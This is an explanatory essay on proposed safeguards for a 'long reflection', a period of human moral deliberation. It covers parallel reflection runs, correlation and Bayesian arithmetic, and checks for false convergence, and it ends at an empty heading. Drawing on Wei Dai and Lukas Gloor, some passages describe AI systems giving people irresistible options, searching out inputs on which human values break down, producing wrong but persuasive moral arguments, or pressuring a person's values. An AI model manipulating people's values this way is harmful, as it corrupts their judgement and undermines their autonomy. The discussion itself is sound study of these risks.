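# Safeguards proposed for keeping prolonged moral reflection on track

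## What a long reflection is and how it could go wrong

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophes that could end its history, would work out what is valuable before making choices it could not take back. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea, and Ord gave it a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). These choices include whether to settle space, how to govern the whole species, and how far to alter the human mind. A mistake about any of them could become permanent through what writers in this field call lock-in, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that nobody can change them afterwards.

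The case for waiting starts from the history of moral change. In *The Long Reflection*, a book excerpt, Ord (2020) observes that persecution and intolerance have declined over the centuries while personal freedom and political equality have grown. He thinks that even the most progressive countries still have a long way to go, and that the modern meat industry inflicts injustices on billions of animals. If the present generation, like earlier ones, lives with wrongs it cannot see, a civilisation that locked in its values today would lock in those wrongs too.

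Ord puts reflection in the middle of three stages. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he compares them to dealing with a house on fire. You put out the flames and install alarms and sprinklers, then work out how to use the house well, then use it. The alarms and sprinklers stand for what he calls existential security, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. He sets no limit on how long reflection should last. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* collects several figures, including Ord's own "centuries (or more)", the tens of thousands of years that the philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues thought possible, and MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

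The long reflection would have to meet a high standard, and Ord concedes that present-day political debate falls well short of it. He wants conclusions that people would still accept a thousand years later, rather than a truce that only reflects the power each rival group happened to hold. If disagreement proves intractable, perhaps because ethics comes down to people's differing preferences, he would accept the best available compromise. He also allows that humanity might survive but reflect badly, then follow a poor path for millions of years without ever turning back, even though it could do so at any time. In his interview, Ord distinguishes this from existential catastrophe because humanity's potential is lost gradually rather than destroyed by a single event.

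### Coherent extrapolated volition

An older, related proposal is to have a machine compute the result of reflection, so that humanity would not have to live through it first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed Fred's decision but failed to help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

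Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should extrapolate the volitions of all humankind. It would start from detailed knowledge of people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The condition about knowing more covers the diamond case. The condition about being more the person one wishes to be covers a harder case, in which Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. Fred is actually acting from hatred, which he believes never justifies killing, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. He includes the condition about growing up together because people form their values in company, and a model of each person reasoning alone would misrepresent them.

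The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and Yudkowsky named three quantities that should lower its confidence in a wish: spread (how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person today). All three should weaken instructions to do something much faster than they weaken warnings. For example, if there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's remote future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, he writes that this may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

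Caution does not remove the problem of path dependence, where the result depends on the order of events or on accidents along the way. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and now has to specify how an AI should behave. Fred would need years of education first. Versions of him with slightly different histories would probably specify different machines, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

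### Whether such a period could happen

Some critics doubt that a long reflection is likely to happen. They argue that a world secure enough to reflect for thousands of years would probably have solved much of moral philosophy already, since the competence needed to control its most dangerous technologies would also have helped greatly with questions of value. They add that designing a working version of something like Yudkowsky's scheme should not take a thousand years. The best reply is that Ord and MacAskill were saying how long a reflection would be justified, not predicting how long it would take. So much depends on the answer that thousands of years would be justified if certainty required them, but it might not. If fast artificial minds did most of the thinking, a few weeks might be enough. The reflection could then be much shorter, but it would still have to come before commitment.

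Critics also dispute that order. The *Long reflection* entry records an objection from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson that eliminating nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space, world government and human enhancement, the same decisions the reflection is meant to inform. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker also asks whether humanity could sustain such a period. Another critique, *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, warns that holding back physical progress in the meantime could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. If these critics are even partly right, any real reflection would start with some commitments already made, and its own restrictions could contribute to its failure.

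### Reflective equilibrium

Much of the thinking in such a period would presumably resemble a method that the philosopher John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. Suppose a woman believes that one must always keep a promise. She then misses a lunch she had promised to attend because she stops to drive an injured cyclist to hospital, and she is sure she did right. So she amends her principle to allow breaking a promise when keeping it would leave someone in serious harm. But the amended principle conflicts with another of her judgements, that it was fine to cancel on her grandmother when a better invitation came along. This time she finds the principle more convincing, so she gives up the judgement. She keeps adjusting in both directions until her principles, her judgements about particular cases and her other beliefs fit together, at which point she is in reflective equilibrium.

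Moral judgements can fit together without being right. The method works on judgements a person already has, and if those are systematically skewed, a coherent set of them may be skewed too. The philosopher Noah McKay raises this problem for humans as a whole, arguing in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* that moral reflection cannot free itself from evolutionary influences because it depends on a grasp of moral properties that people evolved before they began to reflect. More time for reflection would not obviously solve this problem.

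### Values outside their familiar range

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has a related worry about where reflection leads. Machine-learning systems tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training data but can fail badly when they move to unfamiliar ones (distributional shift). They can also fail on inputs crafted for that purpose (adversarial examples), such as a photograph of a panda altered imperceptibly so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of such problems. He once thought of human moral errors as something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning moved him towards a bleaker picture, in which people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and often judge badly outside it.

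A long reflection would take people out of that region almost by design. Dai's examples involve well-meaning AI systems, which could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development fails to keep up. These systems could come up with options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, like a much stronger version of social media. In trying to find out what people most like, they would in effect be searching for inputs on which human values break down. They might even produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments at a person's own request. New technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but Dai expects AI to make them much worse.

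It is uncertain how far the comparison holds. Explicit human reasoning has coped with environments very unlike those it evolved in, whereas an image classifier can fail on pictures almost identical to its training images. Dai grants that people have some protection, because intuition and deliberate reasoning can check each other and people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can err in the same direction, as they do when people reason towards what they want to believe. He suggests that cults and Nazism may be cases where human persuaders misled both.

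People also disagree about whether reflection or instinct deserves more trust. On one view, reflection is dangerous, and instinct stops a person whose grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people. Dai answers that instinct, too, was formed by a narrow set of cases. He imagines a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident, and asks whether the player may shut it down. People have no experience of such a case to inform their instincts, and leaving the game running is not necessarily safe, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

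### Gloor's pitfalls

Lukas Gloor, who writes on ethics without assuming that moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes, considers the same dangers from the perspective of the person reflecting. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he describes the setting he would choose for himself. He would live in a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser and virtual-reality experiments in which copies of him live through different histories, for instance meeting the same philosophers in a different order. This is one design for a reflection process, which is any procedure a person, a group or an artificial mind uses to revise its values through thinking, learning and discussion. A run is a single pass through such a process, from starting point to result.

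Gloor thinks the ways a reflection can fail are avoidable in theory but possibly hard to avoid in practice. The strangeness of the reflection environment could be alienating. Faced with an enormous range of options and an unusually long stretch of time, a person might break down, or might impulsively lock in some set of values just to be finished. He could also become addicted. For example, he might set up an experiment to compare kinds of pleasure and still be inside the pleasure simulations centuries later, with most of his ideals forgotten. Outsiders could attack the process by simulating a person's reflection environment to try to influence the outcome. Some arguments could persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. The AI adviser might exert unintended pressure, since complete neutrality may be impossible, and it could lead a person astray if it wrongly believes it knows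 his values better than he does. Gloor adds that the copies in the experiments may refuse to cooperate.

Ordinary decisions about how to set up a reflection can also lead it astray, even without a breakdown or an attacker. A person who reflects alone for years gets lonely and bored, and one who has company wants to impress her companions and sympathizes with whatever they happen to value. The order of the reading matters too. If a person grows more attached to her principles each time she reaches equilibrium, the arguments she meets early have an advantage over those she meets late. Gloor also notes that safety itself can affect the outcome. Some people commit themselves to a moral cause out of desperation at how much is wrong with the world, and nothing would prompt that desperation in an environment where the outside world is on pause and nobody is poor or ill. It is hard to say which of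 these two settings distorts a person's values and which reveals them.

### Corruption and moral learning

Everything described so far is a form of value drift, a change in values over time. Some drift is corruption, caused by error, manipulation or accident, but some is moral learning, which comes from good reasons or relevant experience and is the purpose of reflecting. A safeguard has to prevent corruption without preventing moral learning, and there is no agreed test for telling them apart.

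Two cases show how hard it is to write a rule that separates good changes of moral view from bad ones. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable method of interrogation, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Gloor imagines a piece of candy so delicious that people who taste it become willing to sell out all their other values for more. They might feel that they had come to accept a morality centred on candy, but an onlooker would think something had gone wrong in how they came to accept it. In both cases an overwhelming sensation changed a moral view without any new argument. Most people would probably say that Hitchens learned something and the candy eaters did not, but a rule against strong sensations would block both changes, and a rule that accepted whatever people felt convinced of afterwards would allow both. Consulting the earlier self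 doesn't obviously solve the problem, since the hunter-gatherer Fred might be appalled by an educated Fred who had learned only truths.

It is unclear what it means for a reflection to go "wrong". If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, a corrupted reflection leads away from them, but people have access to those truths only through more reflection. If there are none, a person can still be mistaken about what Gloor calls her idealised values, the ones she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed. He doubts that such values always exist for her to discover. Separate reflections might leave her equally confident in quite different values, and there might then be no fact about which reflection had gone wrong. A sceptic could go further and ask how a person's values can be wrong at all, when they are the standard by which she judges error. Dai admits that he has no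 definitive answer, but he points out that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A value acquired in childhood from familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and he thinks values randomly extrapolated to alien circumstances are more like the second kind.

In practice, every protection limits learning. Dai observes that a manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the intended values, while a defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and has no comparable measure. Cutting off all outside contact would work as a defence, but it would greatly hinder the person's own moral development. Gloor describes the same trade-off as a spectrum of strategies. A conservative reasoner guards existing convictions against drift, and at the extreme gains nothing from reflection. An open-minded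 one puts off forming convictions in order to learn as much as possible, and may end up with any view at all or never finish. He thinks both extremes are inadvisable for nearly everyone, and that no single point between them is right for everyone.

Writers have proposed eight safeguards. One is to run many reflections in parallel from different starting points and check whether they agree. Three others are to save earlier states and return to them after damage, to keep each episode of deliberation short, and to give earlier selves or unreflecting humans a veto. The remaining four are to restrict persuasion and exposure to dangerous arguments, to separate reflection from competition, to limit self-modification and cognitive enhancement, and to set fixed rules for the process while leaving some way to amend them.

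## Running many reflections in parallel from different starting points

One proposed safeguard is to run several reflections in parallel from different starting points. Someone who reflects only once cannot tell how much of the result was an accident. If Fred the hunter-gatherer gets only one education, he never learns what other teachers would have led him to think. With several runs, accidents show up as differences between them, and no single accident decides the whole outcome.

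Someone first has to choose the starting points, which could be whole cultures, individual people, or one person with several different reading lists. The organisers then isolate the runs from one another and let each continue until it finishes or reaches an agreed date. Afterwards the participants compare their conclusions, and somebody combines them. They could average the conclusions, put them to a vote, hand them to a judge, or give each group a share of humanity's resources to use as its own conclusions recommend. The participants would need to agree on the method before they separate, because afterwards each group will know which method favours it.

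### Who would do the reflecting

The simplest version uses communities of ordinary people. Humanity might divide into twenty societies, each with its own schools and philosophers, that develop separately for several centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who discusses splitting up in his essay *decoupling deliberation from competition*, observes that the moral change people know and trust best happens slowly, as many people talk, refine their norms a little at a time and raise new generations. But real societies differ in many ways at once, so an experimenter would struggle to tell which difference made two of them diverge.

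Gloor's virtual experiments would allow much finer control, but they rely on emulations, working software copies of particular human brains, which do not yet exist. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he imagines someone who wants to know how far her ethics depend on how she came to the subject. One copy of her younger self might encounter effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, in San Francisco and another in Oxford. One might read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer before the blog LessWrong, and another after. Gloor picked these examples because they are common routes into the movement, and he notes that people's ethical views do cluster by place and by what they read first. Other copies could grow up with a different gender, ethnicity or level of family wealth, to test her for bias.

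When an experiment ends, the copy can write up what she learned and leave the decision to the original. If the lesson is too hard to put into words, the original can instead give the copy authority to choose the original's values, but this is riskier. A copy who had tasted Gloor's irresistible candy would use that authority to choose candy, whereas an original who had only read about it could still notice that something had gone wrong. But some of what the copy learned is lost in a report. Hitchens changed his mind about waterboarding because he underwent it, which reading descriptions of it might not have achieved.

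Panels of artificial minds could be faster and cheaper than communities, and organisers could run thousands of them. However, copies of one AI system start with any errors from its training, and copies of one emulated person share her temperament and blind spots. Giving the copies different books to read would remove only some of these similarities.

### The chance that one run goes well

Suppose each of ten independent runs has a 30 per cent chance of going well. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes well is about 97 per cent.

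People can't tell from this calculation which runs are good, and someone who picks one of the ten at random still has only a 30 per cent chance of picking a good one. To benefit from the extra runs, people need a way to recognise good ones, though it can be imperfect. Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of good runs and 20 per cent of bad ones. On average there are three good runs and seven bad ones, so 2.7 good runs and 1.4 bad ones pass. A run picked at random from those that pass is then good about 66 per cent of the time.

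The participants could also let each group keep a tenth of the resources instead of choosing between the groups. The share used well would still be 30 per cent on average, but the chance that no group uses its share well would fall from 70 per cent to 3 per cent. This matters a great deal if a small flourishing civilisation is nearly as good as a vast one, but it makes no difference to the expected total if value grows in proportion to resources.

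The reasoning so far assumes that the runs are independent. If there were a 20 per cent chance that all the participants shared a moral blind spot that ruined every run, each run would need a 0.375 chance of going well when the blind spot was absent to keep its overall chance at 0.3. The chance that at least one of the ten runs goes well would then be 79 per cent, and no number of extra runs could raise it above 80 per cent.

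The length of the reflection also matters. If each run has a 10 per cent chance per century of going irreversibly wrong, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty centuries, and the chance that any of ten runs lasts that long is about 5 per cent. A commenter on Christiano's essay distinguishes three degrees of pessimism: a few groups would go wrong, nearly all would, or every group eventually would. In the last case, groups would have to keep splitting, with continued selection among the parts. The commenter doubts that there is much evidence for widespread permanent backsliding.

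Splitting would help a lot in this example. If a healthy community divided in two whenever another failed, there would always be about ten, and all ten would almost never fail in the same century. But someone would have to identify which communities had failed. Competition could select communities without a judge, but it would keep those that compete well, which may not be the ones that reflect well.

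### Averaging out errors

Parallel runs can also help when every run is somewhat wrong. Suppose there is a correct share of its resources that humanity should devote to nonhuman beings. Each run typically misses it by 20 percentage points, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 runs typically misses by only 2 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

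The gain is much smaller when the errors resemble each other. Write *r* for the correlation between the errors of any two runs, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each run's error has variance *s*², the average of *n* runs has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent runs has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent runs the correlated ones are worth:

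*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 100/20.8, or about 5.

| Number of runs | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Each run's error can be divided into a part that all the runs share and a part of its own. A correlation of 0.2 means the shared part accounts for a fifth of the variance. Averaging removes the individual parts but leaves the shared part, so in the example the average will typically miss by about 9 points however many runs there are. If evolution has skewed everyone's moral judgement in the same direction, as McKay fears, that skew is part of the shared error.

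Statisticians have studied the same problem with forecasters and other sources of information. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on that number tend to be remarkably low. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) starts from their result and examines how much another expert adds when her opinions correlate with those of the experts already consulted. By the formula above, if ten runs have a correlation of 0.2, an eleventh adds about a tenth of an independent run.

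Averaging also works only when the answers lie on a scale, which rival theories of well-being do not. And if many moral questions have no correct answer, as Gloor suspects, averaging the answers to them produces a compromise rather than an estimate.

Pooling the results can also remove the benefit of having at least one good run. Suppose eleven independent runs each have a 30 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. At least one will almost certainly be right, but a majority vote will be right only about 8 per cent of the time, much less often than a single run. People would need to know whether most runs were likely to go well before deciding whether to merge the results or keep them separate.

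### Experiments with several worlds

Sociologists have tried small versions of this design by putting people into several separate copies of the same situation. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They ran two experiments with a total of 14,341 participants, mostly users of a site popular with American teenagers. In each experiment, about 1,400 people chose independently, knowing only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

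In all eight worlds of both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on the popular songs than they were among the independent listeners. Which songs were popular also differed more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the page ranked songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Quality, measured by what people liked when they could not see anyone else's choices, still had some effect. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

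*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to political opinions. The researchers recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments with ten worlds each, and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and professional licences for jurors. Participants in eight worlds of each experiment, but not in the other two, saw which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far.

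In the first experiment, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue in the two worlds without influence. In the worlds with influence, they divided in different ways. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in at least one world and less favourable in at least one other. Most Democrats and few Republicans agreed with a statement about student character in one world, and the sides were reversed in four others. The positions of the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with those of later participants, while the opinions of uninfluenced participants correlated at only 0.18 with the outcomes. Someone living in one of these worlds would have seen two parties with distinct platforms, and might well have looked for deep principles to explain them.

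In the second experiment, participants had to pick an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100, before stating an opinion. Influence was weaker than in the first experiment, and the uninfluenced opinions now predicted the outcomes better than the first ten people did, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.42. Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted people's attention from what others had said to the appeal of the statements. A reflection that made people think about reasons before they took a side might depend less on luck, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure of the cause.

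Neither study involved anything like moral reflection. The typical visitor to the music site listened to just one song, and nobody in either study could argue with anyone else. Macy and colleagues expect conversation would have made social influence much stronger, because people would have felt pressure to conform. But a long reflection would give people time to correct early accidents. A later reanalysis of the music data by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt found that the worlds were gradually converging on the choices of the independent listeners. Macy and colleagues found no such convergence in their own data, but they had shown participants only which party was ahead, not by how much. A few dissenters therefore could not visibly narrow the gap, which made an early lead hard to overturn. Macy and colleagues concede that their worlds might have converged eventually.

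In the experiments, a world of 700 people who influence each other is closer to one judgement than to 700, so adding members to a run helps much less than adding runs. The worlds also drifted apart from identical starting points, so if Gloor's San Francisco copy and his Oxford copy reach different conclusions, the cause could be the city or chance. To tell which, he would need several copies in each city, and would have to check whether the two groups differed by more than the copies within each group did.

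Isolation is also hard to achieve, even on a website. Salganik and colleagues could not physically separate their participants, so they excluded data that might be unsound, for instance because people had compared notes across worlds. Nobody could exclude a civilisation from the analysis in this way.

### Splitting up and coming back together

Isolation stops one group's errors from spreading, but it also keeps out criticism that might correct them. Christiano considers two people, Alice and Bob, who could deliberate together or apart. Together, they can draw on each other's experiences, hear good arguments for a view from someone who takes it seriously, and help keep each other sane. But contact also gives each a reason to manipulate the other, by leaving things out or playing on fears. Because the smarter one will be better at manipulation, both have a reason to make themselves smarter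 as fast as possible, even if they would prefer to go slowly. If they separate, perhaps for a very long time, that pressure goes away. They might still deal with each other in other ways, but Christiano thinks they could not genuinely learn from each other.

Alice and Bob may find it harder to reunite than to separate. Either may have turned hostile while apart, and Bob would have trouble telling an honest report of Alice's reflections from one she designed to exploit him. Christiano thinks it may then be very hard to negotiate in good faith until both reach technological maturity, roughly the point at which no important technologies are left to invent.

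Christiano suggests two remedies, which he calls "exotic". Alice and Bob could share details of their histories, so that each can see how the other reached their conclusions. Or each could join a new, purpose-built community whose origins both of them trust. Sharing histories would require a record that Bob has reason to think is complete, and reading it might expose him to whatever led Alice astray. Joining a new community would give them trustworthy company, but would not obviously reveal what either of them brings to it. Christiano doesn't claim that these remedies would solve the problem, and he expects reconvening to be messy. Alice and Bob might instead avoid separating, and agree early on not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. Larger societies could adopt similar norms, or divide into communities whose members make such agreements with each other.

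A compromise is to alternate between separation and contact. *Parallelizing Rationality*, a post about how groups should think, describes a procedure taken from the writer David Brin in which members first generate ideas separately and then bring them together. This is meant to avoid groupthink, though it may be less efficient. Over centuries, communities could meet every few generations to criticise each other and then part again. But each meeting would also make their errors more alike. If the meetings raised the correlation between their errors from 0.05 to 0.2, a hundred communities would be worth about 5 independent ones instead of about 17. Nobody has measured whether the criticism would improve each community's thinking enough to make up for this loss.

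### Who picks the starting points

The choice of starting points could decide much of the result. If seven of ten runs begin from the same religious tradition and people tend to stay near where they began, the average will lean towards that tradition. Allocating runs by population would favour the groups that are largest today. Giving every tradition one run would favour those that have split into many sects. Letting communities nominate themselves would avoid the need for a central chooser, but it would leave out animals and views that nobody holds yet.

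Diversity matters more than the number of runs. In the table, ten runs with a correlation of 0.05 are worth more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.2. But the most unusual starting points may also be the least promising. Starting one run from a Nazi society would add diversity, but hardly anyone would want its conclusions to count equally with the rest. Excluding it would require the organisers to make a moral judgement before the reflection begins, and they would have to make many others that are less obvious.

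Gloor uses this kind of difficulty to argue against leaving everything to reflection. He asks why, if people are qualified to make such judgements while setting up the process, they can't form some other moral convictions just as early. He adds that people may have better intuitions about basic moral questions than about how to arrange a series of virtual-reality experiments. This is a fair point against anyone who hopes to begin with no commitments. Still, choosing ten starting points that really differ usually commits a person to less than choosing one conclusion.

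### Whether it is acceptable to create the reflecting minds

If each run has a 0.3 chance of going well, on average seven out of ten go badly. If the runs are simulations with conscious participants, seven groups of people could break down, become addicted or lose what they cared about so that others can learn from the runs that succeeded.

Gloor mentions that copies may not always want to cooperate, and they could have good reasons. A copy who grows up in a poor family to test the original for bias has to live in poverty. The original may have consented, but a copy of her younger self never did, and an experiment to find out what she would have believed might not work if she knew about it. Once she has reported back, someone has to decide whether to keep her running, and deleting her might be close to killing her. Isolated communities of ordinary people raise a milder version of the problem.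 Children born into one never agreed to the isolation, and letting them leave or read outside books would weaken it.

None of this shows that creating such minds is always wrong. Parents also create people without their consent, and a copy who spends a long and happy life reflecting may have little reason to object. Organisers could try to avoid the problem by using models too simple to be conscious, but these might also be too simple to show what a real person would conclude.

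## Checking whether separate reflections agree

Two checks can help decide how far to trust the results of several finished runs. One is whether the runs agree with each other. The other, within a single run, is whether the participants have stopped wanting to change their values, which is how a person knows she has reached reflective equilibrium. A reflection that has gone badly wrong can pass both checks through false convergence, which is agreement or stability that comes from a shared error or from the loss of a value.

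### When a run no longer wants to change

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) that stability is a self-referential test, because people use their current morality to decide whether it needs more work. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium hopes the result will do justice to the values she started with, but her rule for stopping doesn't depend on them. She would be just as content to stop at a monstrous morality if it were coherent. Armstrong makes the same point about Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. If the extrapolation went wrong, we could infer only that the resulting volition was coherent and included no wish to extrapolate further.

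He adds that mistakes tend to make a reflection stop too early. A woman might value both the survival of traditional cultures and the freedom of individuals to leave them, and she may work for years to balance the two. If she gives up one of these values, perhaps because she is tired or has just heard a moving speech, the conflict disappears. She then has no reason to reopen the question, so she probably never regains the lost value.

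The longer a reflection lasts, the more this matters. Suppose a society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of abandoning some value by mistake. If it can never recover the value, the chance that the value is gone is 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99 per cent after five thousand. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of recovering the value once it is lost, the chance that the value is missing never rises above 50 per cent.

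A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests a real example: most people in the West no longer put much weight on honouring their ancestors, although doing so is roughly consistent with their other values. Honouring ancestors takes effort, and the dead cannot demand it, so the value could fade without anyone refuting it. It is debatable whether this was corruption or moral learning.

One objection in the same discussion is that dropping a value may not achieve consistency, since the result conflicts with the morality the person began with. On this view, good reflection would redefine old values in better terms while still covering the situations people cared about. Anyone who noticed a conflict with her original values could go back and fix it. Armstrong replies that people are very vulnerable to some kinds of seduction and trickery, and that the hard part is defining which changes are legitimate.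 A person who has stopped caring about a value may also see no reason to restore it.

Asking people at the end whether they approve of how they got there doesn't help much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that this test is too easy to pass. Someone able to brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight.

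Values might also never settle. Another commenter on Armstrong's post observes that no society has yet reached a final set of values, and suggests asking instead what process of change people would want. On that view, a run whose values kept changing would not have failed, though its organisers would still need to choose a date to record its conclusions.

### Remedies for false convergence

Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy. People could reduce errors in the process, settle most moral questions beforehand so that less depends on the process, keep the result close to the starting point, or work out what bad endings have in common and avoid them.

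Settling the questions beforehand would remove most of the reason to reflect. Staying close to the starting morality is more practical, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two moralities. A limit strict enough to stop a society from devoting itself to Gloor's candy might also have stopped a slave-owning society from abolishing slavery.

If bad endings tend to involve lost values, a morality that has become much simpler would be one warning sign. A commenter proposed that people should never resolve an inconsistency in a way that makes their morality less complex. Their morality would then develop like a body of law rather than shrink to something like the Ten Commandments. Armstrong's post *crude measures* had already suggested something similar for choosing an AI's goals. The designers would generate many candidate sets of goals, all about as complex as human values,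 and score them on a rough test such as approval by simulated humans. They would then pick a candidate just above some threshold instead of the top scorer, because maximizing the score on a rough test tends to select cases where the test fails.

A morality that valued only candy would fail this requirement. But Armstrong warns that complexity is a crude measure, and that it is generally easy to think of a bad situation that is very complex. An elaborate caste system, for example, could be as complex as any decent morality. The requirement could also block moral progress. One commenter imagines someone who believes in one set of moral rules for people of one race and another for everyone else. If he decided that the same rules applied to everybody, his morality would become simpler and much better.

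In a later post, *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, Armstrong suggests judging the end result as well as each step towards it. He takes his example from population ethics, which asks how to compare futures containing different numbers of people. A well-known argument starts with a happy population and makes a long series of small changes, such as adding more people with happy lives or spreading happiness more equally. Each change seems acceptable, but together they lead to the "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than the original one. Someone who checks only the steps has to accept this conclusion, whereas judging the result as well allows her to reject it and infer that one of the steps was wrong, even if she can't say why.

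Her inference could be mistaken. A commenter points out that the conflict shows there is an error somewhere, but the error could be in her judgement of the conclusion. People who could overrule any result they found repugnant would have some protection against corruption, but they could also dismiss whatever they most needed to learn.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between runs doesn't have this circularity, since no run is judging itself. How much it proves depends on how often runs would agree if the process were unsound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

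odds that the process is sound, after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if sound ÷ chance of agreement if unsound)

Suppose the organisers start with even odds that the runs are sound, and think that sound runs would agree 80 per cent of the time. If unsound runs make independent errors, they will rarely all make the same mistake, so they might agree only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement would then raise the odds that the runs are sound to 80 to 1, or about 99 per cent. But if a shared bias would make unsound runs agree 60 per cent of the time, agreement would raise the odds only to 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent.

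Usually nobody knows whether there is a shared bias. The table shows what happens when the organisers think there might be one.

| Chance of a shared bias, if the process is unsound | Chance that unsound runs agree | Confidence after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 92% |
| 50% | 30.5% | 72% |
| 100% | 60% | 57% |

Even a 10 per cent suspicion of shared bias raises the remaining chance that the process is unsound from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 13. More runs would hardly help, because they could bring the chance of accidental agreement close to zero but would not remove any shared bias, so confidence could never exceed 93 per cent. Correlation between runs limits the value of averaging for the same reason.

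Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are few possible answers. Two unsound runs that each pick at random between yes and no will agree half the time. By the same calculation, agreement on a yes-or-no question raises confidence from 50 to only 62 per cent. Two unsound runs are much less likely to reach the same detailed conclusion by chance.

People can also agree because nobody has yet asked them about the cases that divide them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses today's broad agreement that health, wealth and autonomy are good. These are useful for almost any purpose, so a person who thinks only pleasure matters and a person who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want better hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might want lives of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences,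 which the second might think worse than ordinary lives. To find out whether two runs agree, the organisers would have to ask what each would do with almost unlimited power.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people today have done very little moral reflection. Two walkers who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles. If separate reflections from similar starting points agree after a few years, this may only mean that they haven't gone far enough to diverge.

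Simulated debates between language models show that agreement from different starting points can be misleading. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of six AI agents debated public questions for three rounds. On a question about housing, groups built on the model GPT-4.1-mini ended with an average of 4.3 agents on position A when all six began on position B, and 3.8 when all six began on A. Both averages were above the 3.2 that would have matched the population. Someone who saw only these results might have mistaken the model's own leanings for evidence that A was right. However, there were at most four groups on each side, and in some other cases the starting positions did affect where the groups ended.

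### Changing the order of the arguments

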